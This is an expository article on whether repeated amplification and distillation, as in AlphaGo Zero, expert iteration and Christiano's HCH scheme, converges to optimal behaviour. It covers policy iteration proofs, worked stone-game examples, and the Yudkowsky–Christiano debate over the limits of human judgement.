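# Does repeated amplification and distillation reach optimal behaviour in the limit?

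## Amplification, distillation and what "optimal in the limit" means

Some methods of training AI systems alternate between two steps, amplification and distillation. Amplification runs a model many times, either within a search or on separate parts of a problem, to reach a better decision than the model gives in a single run. Distillation then trains the model to give that better decision directly. The next round of amplification uses the improved model.

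The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that the AI company DeepMind (2017) presented in October of that year. In the same month Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed that a similar cycle could train systems for tasks that only people can judge. Each round is meant to start from a better model than the last, but the cycle need not stop where behaviour is best. The claim that it reaches optimal behaviour in the limit combines several claims, and "in the limit" can refer to four different quantities.

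### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

Two players of Go place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Both see the whole board, and the rules settle who has won. AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes a position and returns a probability for each move together with an estimate of how likely the player to move is to win. The move probabilities are a policy: a rule that gives an action or answer for each situation. The estimate is an estimate of value, which means the average result that a given policy obtains from a situation onwards. (Value under best play is a different number, the result when both sides choose perfectly from there on.)

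The network starts with random weights, so its first moves are arbitrary. What improves them is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a search that samples lines of play and gives more samples to moves that look good or that it has little tried. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe it step by step. Each simulation begins at the current position and walks down the tree of positions already examined, taking at each position s the move a with the highest sum

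Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the sum of those counts over all moves at s, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high network probability and few visits. It shrinks as visits to a move accumulate, so Q increasingly determines the choice. When the walk reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the average for every move along the path with the result. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program converts the visit counts at the current position into a new set of move probabilities, π. These usually pick much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities, p.

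AlphaGo Zero plays whole games against itself in this way, and each position yields a training record: the position, the search probabilities π and the eventual winner z, written as +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the value estimate v towards the actual result. The sum pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and this is the distillation. The new network then guides the next searches, which are stronger for it, and so the target moves on. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" and class the whole procedure as an approximate form of policy iteration, an older algorithm that alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and using the estimates to choose better actions.

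In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of the points in 400 test games against the best network so far. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped that test in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go by the same loop, but it has a single network that training updates continually. A "round" is therefore a convenient unit for counting, and the loop doesn't need sharp breaks between rounds.

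Three days of this, with 4.9 million games of self-play, produced a program that won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A second run lasted about 40 days, with 29 million games and a network twice as deep. In a later tournament, the resulting program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the same network without search had a rating of 3,055. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. Even after 29 million games, distillation had still not transferred a large part of the search's strength to the network. The gap somewhat overstates how much was missing, because the tournament allowed five seconds a move, about twelve times as long as the search had during training.

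### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed the same loop independently in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They called it expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The "expert" is a slow, strong tree search, and the "apprentice" is a faster but weaker neural network. In each iteration, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert works out what to play in them, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the expert. The search then uses the new apprentice to improve the expert.

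Earlier work had already trained networks to imitate a tree search on Atari games, but that search stayed fixed and did not use the network, so the network never had a stronger search to learn from. Feeding the apprentice back into the search creates a loop, and the Hex experiments suggest how much that step can add. A search guided by the apprentice won 97% of its games against the plain search the apprentice had learned from, although consulting the network halved its speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

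Anthony and colleagues also say that progress depends on the gap between the apprentice and the improved expert, which caps how much a round can gain, and on how close the new apprentice comes to the expert it imitates. Their final player beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, in 75.3% of games at equal numbers of simulations. They note that their training curves do not suggest that the algorithm had converged.

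### People in place of the search

Christiano's proposal keeps the loop but changes the amplification procedure. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes a weak policy A, any procedure that calls A many times "to produce more intelligent judgments", and training that teaches A to reach those judgments without running the compute-intensive procedure. The procedure is tree search in AlphaGo Zero, but in another system it might be breaking a question into pieces and answering each one separately.

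Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) gave a concrete version of the scheme in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person H receives a question Q, puts subquestions one at a time to copies of the model X, up to a fixed number, and answers Q after seeing the subanswers. The composite of H and the copies is written Amplify^H(X), and X learns to predict its answers by ordinary supervised learning. At the start X answers at random, so the composite is no better than H alone, and X learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too.

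One task in the paper illustrates the mechanism. The model sees a permutation of 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after up to 64 applications of the permutation. A question about 64 applications splits into one about where the item goes in the first 32 and one about where it goes from there in the next 32. Each of those splits again, until the question is about a single application, which anyone can look up. On five algorithmic tasks like this, with a hand-written program standing in for the person, the loop learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. This shows that the training process can work when someone supplies good ways of splitting questions. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show whether people can split up the messier questions that interest the researchers.

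They say the key difference from expert iteration is that, in the scheme with people, "there is no external objective to guide learning". The rules of Go fix the objective that the search works towards, whereas here what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the subanswers. In the discussion under his 2017 post, Christiano had already agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

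The 2017 post also says that AlphaGo Zero "converges towards a fixed point" of its policy improvement operator. A fixed point is a policy that one more round of amplification and distillation leaves unchanged. For AlphaGo Zero, this would be a network whose move probabilities already equal those the search returns. For the version with people, the fixed point is called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). It is a person answering with the help of copies of the same person, who may consult further copies.

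### Four quantities that can grow

Let A stand for amplification, D for distillation and πₖ for the policy after k rounds. Each round is then πₖ₊₁ = D(A(πₖ)), and a fixed point is a policy π with D(A(π)) = π. "In the limit" may refer to different limits, which have different effects. It may mean only that the number of rounds grows while A and D stay the same, or it may also mean that A becomes a longer search or that D uses more data or a larger model.

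Small improvements can compound over repeated rounds. Suppose that H always asks three subquestions and that X imitates perfectly. After one round, X matches a single person. After two, it matches a person with three assistants, or a team of four. It matches a team of 13 after three rounds and a team of 29,524 after ten. In this sense, Christiano and colleagues describe the final agent as approximating "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

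More search per round strengthens the target. A network that 1,600 simulations leave unchanged might still change under a million, so each amount of search has its own fixed points. AlphaGo Zero's games end after at most 722 moves, so a search that followed every line of play to its end would find a best move whatever network it started from, and repeated rounds would be unnecessary. The kind of search also matters. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) varied the search in Hex from 200 to 1,600 iterations a move and found that tree search gained much more from the extra iterations than a simpler method that never adapts its simulations to what it has found.

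More training data brings the distilled policy closer to the amplified one, at least in the situations that the data contain. A million more records of common openings do not improve play in a rare endgame. Training therefore also needs coverage, which means that it keeps visiting every situation on which the result depends. To improve coverage, AlphaGo Zero's designers had the program choose the first 30 moves of each self-play game partly at random, and they added noise to the search so that it might try any move. In the question-answering scheme, the training questions have to include all the subquestions that arise along the way, as well as the questions that someone wants answered.

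A larger model can represent policies that a smaller one cannot. If the network is too small, the loop can stall even though the search still finds better moves, because the network cannot learn them without getting worse elsewhere. Another round of amplification and distillation then leaves the policy unchanged, so D(A(π)) = π, although A(π) is better than π.

Published results rarely separate these quantities. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used more games, longer training and a larger network than the three-day run, and its designers also retuned the search settings, so the stronger result cannot be credited to any one of these changes. Theoretical statements tend to take several limits at once. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) states that imitating the amplified human leads to HCH given a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which requires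 infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. He does not list more amplification per round; in this scheme, the depth comes from repetition.

### Two endpoints

A policy is optimal if no other policy does better in any situation, judged by a standard fixed outside the training loop. In Go, that standard is the result under the rules against best play. Whether a policy is a fixed point depends only on how it compares with the policy the loop produces from it, not on any outside standard.

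A fixed point of the loop may not be optimal. If amplification consisted of asking the model once and copying out its answer, and distillation imitated that answer perfectly, every policy would be a fixed point, including one that loses every game. An optimal policy may also not be a fixed point, because a search with few simulations and a poor value estimate can shift probability away from a winning move, so that a round of training makes a perfect player worse. The loop may also cycle among several policies and never converge.

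Repeated amplification and distillation thus reaches optimal behaviour when the policy that the loop no longer changes is also the best policy by an outside standard. On one view, the two provably coincide if amplification improves the policy exactly and distillation copies the improvement exactly. Critics of extending this claim to human judgement object that the endpoint there is only what the amplified judgement settles into, not an optimum. A further view is that the endpoint, whatever its merits, describes no system that anyone can build. A critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) comes close to this view, finding no "concrete setup" in which Christiano's whole scheme works.

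## The argument that exact improvement and exact imitation reach the optimum

Under ideal conditions, repeated amplification and distillation leads to optimal behaviour. Suppose a problem has finitely many situations, finitely many actions in each, and a fixed rule that scores every outcome. Suppose also that either the process must end or later rewards count for less than earlier ones. In every situation, amplification finds the action with the best result, assuming the current policy takes over afterwards, and distillation copies those actions without error. Then no round makes the policy worse in any situation, and every round improves it in at least one until it is optimal, which takes finitely many rounds from any starting point.

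This procedure is policy iteration, which *From Convex Optimization to MDPs* (2021) traces to Ronald Howard in 1960 and Richard Bellman in 1966. The proof is easiest to follow with a game small enough to solve by hand. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. The situation is the number of stones left, and a policy specifies whether to take one or two stones in each situation.

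### Why lookahead cannot make a policy worse

It helps to begin with a single decision-maker, whose opponent (if there is one) plays in a fixed way. Write r(s, a) for the immediate reward of action a in situation s, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that situation s′ comes next. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward with each step of delay: at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away is worth about 0.73 now. In a game that must end, γ can simply be 1. The value of a policy π then satisfies

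V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next situations. There is one such equation for each situation, and solving them all is the step that Howard's method calls policy evaluation. Policy improvement comes next. It works out what each action would bring if the decision-maker took it once and then went back to π:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′).

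The new policy, π′, takes the action with the highest Q in each situation and keeps the old action when no other action has a higher Q. This one-step lookahead is the amplification, and adopting π′ is the distillation.

The old action was among the candidates, so Q^π(s, π′(s)) is at least V^π(s). That is, using π′ for one move and π afterwards is at least as good as using π throughout. The same holds in the next situation, so using π′ for two moves is at least as good as using it for one, and so on. After k moves, either the game is over or the part of the total that still depends on π has a weight of γ^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Hence V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every situation, which is the policy improvement theorem. *CertRL* (2020) includes a version of its proof written for Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof.

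Suppose that the opponent in the stone game always takes one stone, and that the learner starts with the same policy. When the learner moves first, it wins from odd piles and loses from even ones. Lookahead shows that taking two stones is better at every even pile. This wins at once from a pile of two. From a larger even pile, it leaves an even number, and the opponent then takes one stone and leaves an odd pile, from which the learner wins. After one round, the learner therefore takes one stone from odd piles and two from even piles, and beats this opponent from every pile.

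If each round makes the policy strictly better in at least one state and worse in none, the loop can never return to an earlier policy. Since there are finitely many policies, the loop must stop. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lists as an advantage of Howard's method that it reaches an exact optimal policy in finitely many steps from any starting point. The proof still has to show that the loop cannot stop before reaching an optimal policy.

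### The equation at a fixed point

When lookahead finds nothing better, the value of the policy already equals the best Q in every situation. Written out, this is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

which is Bellman's optimality equation. The values of an optimal policy must satisfy it, because otherwise one more lookahead would improve on them. The converse is what the argument needs: a policy whose values satisfy the equation is optimal. That follows if the equation has only one solution. Discounting supplies one proof of this and a guaranteed end to the game supplies another.

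In the discounted case, let T be one round of lookahead, which turns a list of values V into the list on the right-hand side of Bellman's equation. If two lists differ by at most d in any situation, the discounted sums for each action differ by at most γd, and so do the two maxima. T therefore multiplies the largest difference between any two lists by at most γ, which makes it a contraction. Because T leaves solutions of the equation unchanged, it could not bring two different solutions closer together, so there is only one solution, V*. No policy can do better than V*, since lookahead never lowers a policy's values and repeated lookahead makes them converge to V*.

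By the same inequality, k lookaheads from any starting values reduce the largest error to at most γ^k times its original size. At γ = 0.9, 44 lookaheads reduce it to below 1% of that size. *Contractive Models*, a chapter of a textbook on dynamic programming, derives these results and adds that k rounds of policy iteration bring the values at least as close to the optimum as k plain lookaheads from the first policy's values, although each round of policy iteration takes more computation.

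### Working back from the end of the game

Games that must end need no discount. The stone game shows why, and now both players choose their moves freely. Let V(n) be the value of a pile of n stones to the player about to move. Whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so a move that leaves m stones is worth −V(m), and one-move lookahead gives

V(n) = max( −V(n−1), −V(n−2) ),

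with only the first option when n is 1. The empty pile has the value −1, because the other player has just taken the last stone. Set every other entry to 0 at the start. In each round, look one move ahead from every pile, using the values of the previous round, and store the results.

| Stones left | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
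| 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In round 1, lookahead finds that a player can clear a pile of one or two stones. In round 2, it finds that every move from a pile of three leaves the opponent a won pile, so a pile of three is lost. Piles of four and five are won in round 3, because a player can leave three, and a pile of six is lost in round 4. Each further multiple of three takes another two rounds, so a pile of 21 takes 14. A game from 21 stones also lasts 14 moves if the winner always leaves a multiple of three, since each pair of moves then removes three stones.

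The general proof uses induction to show that after k rounds, the table is correct for every situation from which the game must end within k moves. This holds for k = 0 because the rules fix the score of a finished game. If it holds for k, then a situation at most k + 1 moves from the end leads only to situations with correct entries, so lookahead takes the maximum of correct numbers and the new entry is also correct. The bound can be higher than necessary. For a pile of 21 it gives 21 rounds, since the game lasts 21 moves if both players always take one stone, but 14 rounds suffice because one good move is enough to establish a win.

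Lookahead can find good moves before the values are correct. After round 1 the entry for four stones is still 0, but lookahead already ranks taking one stone, which leaves an undecided pile, above taking two, which leaves a won pile for the opponent. Deeper lookahead also reduces the number of rounds needed. A two-move search does two rounds' work in one, so it would settle the pile of 21 in seven rounds. A 14-move search would need only one round, but in larger games the computation needed for exact search rises steeply with depth.

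Storing the result of each lookahead in this way is value iteration, which never fully evaluates any policy. Value iteration and Howard's method are the two ends of a family of methods that differ in how many steps they follow the current policy before improving it again. *Contractive Models* proves that the whole family converges under the same assumptions.

### When both players learn

A program that trains by self-play changes its opponent whenever it changes itself, but the policy improvement theorem above applies to a fixed opponent. Silver and colleagues remark that algorithms based on value or policy iteration extend naturally to games with alternating moves. This is right for value iteration, and the result is already in Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work. Policy iteration needs more care, as Winnicki and Srikant explain in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum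 Markov Games* (2023).

The stone game shows the difficulty. If both players always take one stone, the player to move wins from a pile of three. One round of lookahead produces the improved policy described earlier, which takes two stones from even piles. When both players use it, the player to move loses from three, because the opponent takes the remaining two. The measured value of that pile has fallen from +1 to −1, although the policy is better. The player to move also loses from four stones, a pile from which a perfect player wins.

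The problem is temporary in this game. Once play is correct for all smaller piles, the values that lookahead uses are correct, so the next decision is too, and the induction still works. In games that can go on forever, the problem may persist. Winnicki and Srikant study discounted games in which the two players may move at the same time, which include turn-taking games as a special case. A simple method from 1969 improves both players' current policies together, but in 1978 van der Wal gave an example in which it never converges. An older method, by Hoffman and Karp, does converge, but it must solve a complete one-player problem in each round to find the opponent's best reply. Winnicki and Srikant prove that the simple method converges, with an error that shrinks exponentially, if a sufficiently deep lookahead replaces the one-step improvement. This gives some theoretical support for AlphaZero's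 design, since AlphaZero looks many moves ahead, but the result assumes a lookahead that Monte Carlo tree search only approximates.

### Where the proof uses each assumption

The proof needs seven things, and each comes in at an identifiable step.

The induction starts from a fixed outside standard of success, a score for finished games that the loop cannot alter. If the empty pile began at 0 like every other pile and nothing held it at −1, lookahead would return 0 for every pile, and any policy would count as a fixed point. If someone set the empty pile to +1, the loop would converge just as reliably, but to optimal play in the game where taking the last stone loses. Four stones would then be a lost pile and three a won one. The loop's optimum is always relative to the score it contains. In a small instance of this, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which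 gives a definite result for any final position, but scored its tournament games by Chinese rules.

Exact search enters where the proof moves from "lookahead found nothing better" to Bellman's equation, which requires that nothing better exists. Suppose the search never tries taking two stones from a pile of five. It then rates five as lost and six as won, both wrongly, and further rounds leave these ratings as they are. The search does not, however, have to jump to the best action straight away. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, analyse a loop that imitates its own behaviour, giving each action more weight the better its result:

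new π(a | s) = π(a | s) · Q^π(s, a) / V^π(s),

with all rewards positive. If two actions lead to totals of 1 and 3, an even split between them becomes 25% to 75% after one round and 10% to 90% after two. They prove that the policy's values rise to the optimum in the limit. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however, so a policy certain of a bad action would be a fixed point of this loop.

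Distillation must be exact because the theorem's chain of inequalities applies only to π′, not to any other policy that training might produce. If the table records +1 for three stones in every round, whatever lookahead returns, the loop settles on 4, 7 and 10 as lost piles instead of 6, 9 and 12. A single persistent mistake at a small pile therefore leads to wrong assessments of much larger ones. Error bounds address how far small errors of this kind can shift the result.

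Distillation can be exact only if some setting of the model gives the right answers, a condition called representational sufficiency. A model that distinguishes only odd piles from even ones cannot play the stone game perfectly, however long it trains, because the right move is to take two stones from a pile of two but one from a pile of four. The model must also be able to represent the targets along the way, not just the final answer. In an example from *Contractive Models*, one situation leads to a second, which then repeats forever, and every step scores 0, so both true values are 0. The model can store only pairs of the form (r, 2r), which include the correct pair (0, 0). With γ = 0.9, lookahead turns (r, 2r) into (1.8r, 1.8r), and the closest pair the model can store, by least squares, is (1.08r, 2.16r), so the error grows by 8% every round.

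The proof needs its inequalities to hold in every situation, so training must cover every situation. If the training games always start from 21 stones and both players always take two, they visit only odd piles. Lookahead never updates the entry for two stones, so the entry for three never falls to −1, and the entry for 21 stays at 0 permanently. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, identify a milder form of this problem in AlphaZero, which starts its training games at the opening position and chooses moves at random only near the start, so it explores late positions less thoroughly. They started many of the games from an archive of earlier positions instead. In Connect Four and in Go on a 9 by 9 board, the altered program learned more from the same amount of training and beat the standard version head-to-head.

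The loop also has to run for enough rounds. After 13 rounds the table still has 0 for the pile of 21. For policy iteration with a discount γ, the finite number of policies gives a very large bound on the rounds needed, and *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) gives a much smaller one. The loss of an action is the reward given up by taking it once and playing perfectly afterwards, and L is the largest loss among the current policy's choices. After k more rounds, every choice has a loss of at most L · γ^k / (1 − γ). Once γ^k is smaller than 1 − γ, the choice whose loss was L is permanently eliminated. At γ = 0.9 this takes 22 rounds. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 59,049 policies but at most 20 bad choices to eliminate, so 440 rounds are always enough. With infinitely many policies, the loop may approach the optimum without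 ever reaching it.

### Loops without an end or a discount

Termination or discounting is the last of the seven. Its absence damages the argument most, because the loop can then stop in the wrong place even when search and copying are perfect. The simplest case has one situation and one action, which gives no reward and leads back to the same situation. *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (2026) uses this case to show that Bellman's equation can have more than one solution without a discount. The equation becomes V = V, which every number solves. With γ = 0.9, it becomes V = 0.9V, which only 0 solves.

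When the problem includes an exit, this failure can stop the loop at a policy that is not optimal. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2016) works through such cases. Suppose staying gives a reward of 0 and leaving gives −1, so the best policy is to stay for ever, with value 0. If the loop starts from the policy that leaves at once, lookahead compares leaving now with staying for one step and then leaving. Both are worth −1, so lookahead finds no improvement and the loop can stop there. A discount factor of 0.9 would break the tie, because leaving one step later would be worth −0.9.

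Now suppose leaving earns 1 instead. Bellman's equation is V = max(1, V), which holds for every V of at least 1. If the stored value is 5, lookahead returns 5 again in each round, so the policy always stays and receives nothing. Methods that learn from samples can fail in the same way. *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (2026) describes a problem in which the best action reaches a goal with probability one half and another action only returns to the same situation. The learned value of the useless action can settle at one half or any higher number, and the learner may come to prefer that action.

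The remedy is to fix the values of situations where the process can get trapped. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) proves that, for tasks specified by a temporal logic formula, the equation for a policy's value has a unique solution exactly when there is a discount or when every situation in a closed set that fails the task has the value zero. In the stone game, each move shrinks the pile and the empty pile has a fixed score, so no such trap can arise. AlphaGo Zero's limit on the length of a game prevents such traps in Go.

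### Why AlphaZero is approximate policy iteration

AlphaGo Zero uses tree search for both steps of Howard's method. The search's move probabilities provide the improvement, and the results of games played with the search provide the evaluation. The search looks several moves ahead, while Howard's improvement step looks only one move ahead. Anthony and colleagues point out the same difference for expert iteration.

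Two of the seven assumptions hold, because the rules determine the score and the limit on moves guarantees that each game ends. AlphaZero and its predecessor relax the other five. The search leaves most of the tree unexplored. Training fits the network by gradient descent to positions from the latest 500,000 games, so the copy is inexact and positions outside those games have no direct influence on it. Nobody has shown that the network can represent perfect play, and training stops after a finite time.

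Evaluation is approximate too. Howard's method computes the value of the current policy exactly, while AlphaZero can only estimate it from the results of individual games. Those games include deliberately exploratory moves, so the estimates are for a somewhat weaker policy than the one the search would otherwise follow. Trudeau and Bowling state that the search gives most visits to the moves with the highest estimated values, and that it improves the policy only as long as those estimates are accurate enough. AlphaGo Zero's test games between new and old networks are a partial safeguard, because they measure average performance over the positions that arise in them, while the theorem guarantees a policy that is at least as good in every situation.

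A convergence proof does exist for a loop of this general shape. Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, divide each round into exploration, improvement and supervised learning, and replace the exact assumptions with weaker ones:

- At any position, the improvement step must bring the estimated value and policy closer to the optimum by a set factor on average.
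- Supervised learning must extend this accuracy to all positions, and may multiply the error by no more than a constant.
- Exploration must visit a representative set of positions within a finite expected time.

If these conditions hold, the expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The search has to reduce the error by a larger factor than the learning step increases it. In the worked case, the learning step copies the values of nearby positions and can multiply the value error by four, so the search has to cut the error to an eighth for each round to halve it.

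Shah and colleagues prove that a version with tree search, nearest-neighbour learning and random exploration meets all three conditions, given a sufficiently smooth game. The search and the training data must both grow as the permitted error shrinks, so the limit is taken in several quantities at once. If ten numbers describe a position, halving the final error takes roughly 16,000 times as many samples. Their lower bound implies that any method needs about 4,000 times as many for the hardest games. The theorem applies to AlphaZero itself only if deep networks satisfy the condition on supervised learning, and Shah and colleagues think existing techniques cannot fully prove how such networks generalise.

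## The objection that the limit of human judgement is not an optimum

In the stone game, the rules score the empty pile at −1, and every other entry in the table is derived from that score. A person who answers questions with the help of copies has no such score to start from. If the loop still settles, it settles on what that person would conclude with a great deal of help, which may not be the best answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, raised this objection with Christiano in 2018. Christiano granted most of the premise but disputed how much it matters.

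### What the loop settles on

Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, defines the endpoint by means of a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as a person would answer it if that person could consult the same machine. Write H(Q, f) for the answer that the person H gives to question Q when H can put further questions to f. HCH is then a function f for which

f(Q) = H(Q, f) for every question Q.

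As in Bellman's equation, the unknown appears on both sides, and the solutions are fixed points. But Bellman's equation also contains rewards that come from outside the loop, whereas here everything except f comes from H. Christiano calls HCH the best way he knows to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but says it has plenty of problems.

Limiting the depth of the recursion gives versions of HCH that are not defined in terms of themselves. HCH₀ is H answering alone, and HCHₙ is H answering with access to HCHₙ₋₁. If imitation is exact, the first round produces HCH₀, so k rounds produce HCHₖ₋₁. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, notes that even the version without a depth limit is a family of schemes, which vary with who H is and how long each copy has to think, not counting the time its helpers take.

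*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, treats HCH as the limiting case of a tree of helpers, with no cap on the number of calls to a person. Ought would like a guarantee that, for any task and any "achievable" quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough. The tree would then get as good as trees of its kind can get, which may not be as good as possible.

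Suppose H is sure that 7 × 8 is 54 and never thinks to check. Every copy shares the belief, so HCHₙ returns 54 at every depth, and another round of training doesn't change the answer. A more careful H might ask a helper to add up seven eights, see 56 and drop the belief. So depth can correct mistakes, but only those that H's own habits of checking reveal.

Since nobody can run an unlimited tree of people, Christiano also defines variants of HCH based on a given learning system. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what the person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Christiano expects its answers to be worse than P's prediction of HCH, because the person's helpers in HCHᴾ are themselves predictions by P, errors included. But HCHᴾ is easier to implement, because a real person can consult P's predictions and supply training data, while nobody can observe the ideal tree.

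Christiano says that HCHᴾ is by definition no more capable than P, since each of its answers is a single output of P. If P cannot carry out some calculation in one run, HCHᴾ cannot either, however many rounds of training came before. A person consulting HCHᴾ might still manage the calculation by splitting it into parts. The loop would then have stalled, as it does when a network is too small to learn what its search finds. Christiano doesn't know whether HCHᴾ even reaches P's full ability, and his intuition is that it probably does not. He is more hopeful about max-HCH, in which a reinforcement learner looks for the answer that the person would rate most highly after consulting max-HCH.

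### The Go network that stops improving

Yudkowsky's counterexample is a Go program without tree search. The program is a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself and can run for any number of steps before returning a move. Its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. To amplify it, someone trains a second network to produce, directly from the board, the internal state the recurrent network reaches after 100 steps. The recurrent network then starts from that state and runs for another 200 steps, and the second network learns to produce that result too. The person hopes that repeating this will yield ever stronger play, because the original network was built to win.

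The hope fails if, as Yudkowsky stipulates, the network's improvement levels off as it runs longer. Even perfect copying only lets the program skip ahead on a path it would have followed anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that its Elo rating starts at 1,000 and that every 100 steps halve the distance to 2,000. The first round brings it to 1,500, and later rounds bring it closer to 2,000 but never past it. Nothing in the procedure measures the shortfall, because the training target is the network's own later output. Once that output stops changing, there is no error left to reduce.

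AlphaGo Zero imitates its own search too, but it also learns from the results of finished games. If the network rates a lost position as won, it loses games from that position once the opponent plays well enough, and training lowers the estimate. In the discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a commenter asks whether the scheme with people isn't grounded in the same way, since a person must eventually answer without consulting a model. The reply is that this holds when collecting training data but not inside the amplification step. Someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, but a tree of simulated conversations produces no comparable signal. Christiano had this difference in mind when he called AlphaGo Zero "better-grounded", and he cites it as one reason to run experiments.

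Yudkowsky's network is imaginary, but real ones can behave like it. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examine the hierarchical reasoning model, a recurrent network that solves puzzles over a series of internal steps. They find that it has several fixed points and settles on the first one it reaches, which can be a wrong answer, and stays there for a while or for good. It can fail even on a puzzle with one unknown cell. When it succeeds, the answer tends to become right at a single critical step instead of improving gradually. Their study examines how one trained network behaves as it runs, which is the premise of Yudkowsky's example, but does not test repeated distillation.

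### "Good enough" in place of "optimal"

Christiano agrees that amplification does no better than letting the person think for an arbitrarily long time. He doesn't count this as a strong objection, because he expects people, even if each has only a little time, to eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face. On this view, a person can keep improving beyond the point where the Go network stops, because the network has only one way of refining a move, while a person who is stuck can try another method or write down a procedure for someone else to follow.

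The reply replaces the claim that no other policy does better with a prediction about people. Yudkowsky accepts part of the prediction, saying that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would make the difficulty less severe. But he understood the scheme to limit each person to about a day, since nobody could collect enough training examples from people who each work for a month. He asks how a system of such people could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus, if each person starts out knowing only arithmetic and can get only as far as algebra in a day.

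Christiano (2019) had already raised a problem of this kind in *Capability amplification*, an essay first published in 2016. He imagines that copies of one person have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each copy lasts a day and none has encountered calculus. There may be no sequence of lessons that gets such a person to understand the theory within a day. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, who must still write individual sentences that convey the theory correctly, which he says sounds hard.

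In a comment on the HCH post, cousin_it asks about a tree with ten levels of people, who each have one day and can put ten questions to the level below. The tree would contain 1,111,111,111 working days, or about three million years. Christiano thinks this is roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people can pass each other pointers to stored material as well as short messages. He says that it is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic. Cousin_it replies that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

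*Weak HCH accesses EXP* gives a strategy that lets the tree decide any problem a computer can decide in exponential time, so the tree does not lack computing power. But it can compute an answer even if no one in it has judged the question. Ought points out that if each person carries out one step of a simple universal computer, the tree can run any program. Yudkowsky's concern is that the system's ability would then come from a program that none of the people understands, and their good sense would not affect the outcome. Christiano agrees that amplification is useful only if capability can grow without that kind of optimisation. He thinks they disagree about how far people can break intellectual work into parts, and he wants to settle this by trying concrete tasks.

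### Obstructions

*Capability amplification* also defines terms for describing where a loop gets stuck. Let A⁺ be the policy that results from amplifying A. A ⪰ B means that people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation that might arise in practice. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if C is reachable from another policy that is itself reachable from A. All these policies belong to a class that is efficient to run, such as ten-layer networks.

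An obstruction is a division of that class into a lower and an upper part, such that no policy in the lower part can be amplified to be at least as good as any policy in the upper part. If some policy can't be reached from the starting policy, an obstruction exists, because we can take the reachable policies as the lower part and the rest as the upper part. If amplifying a lower policy could match an upper one, the upper one would also be reachable.

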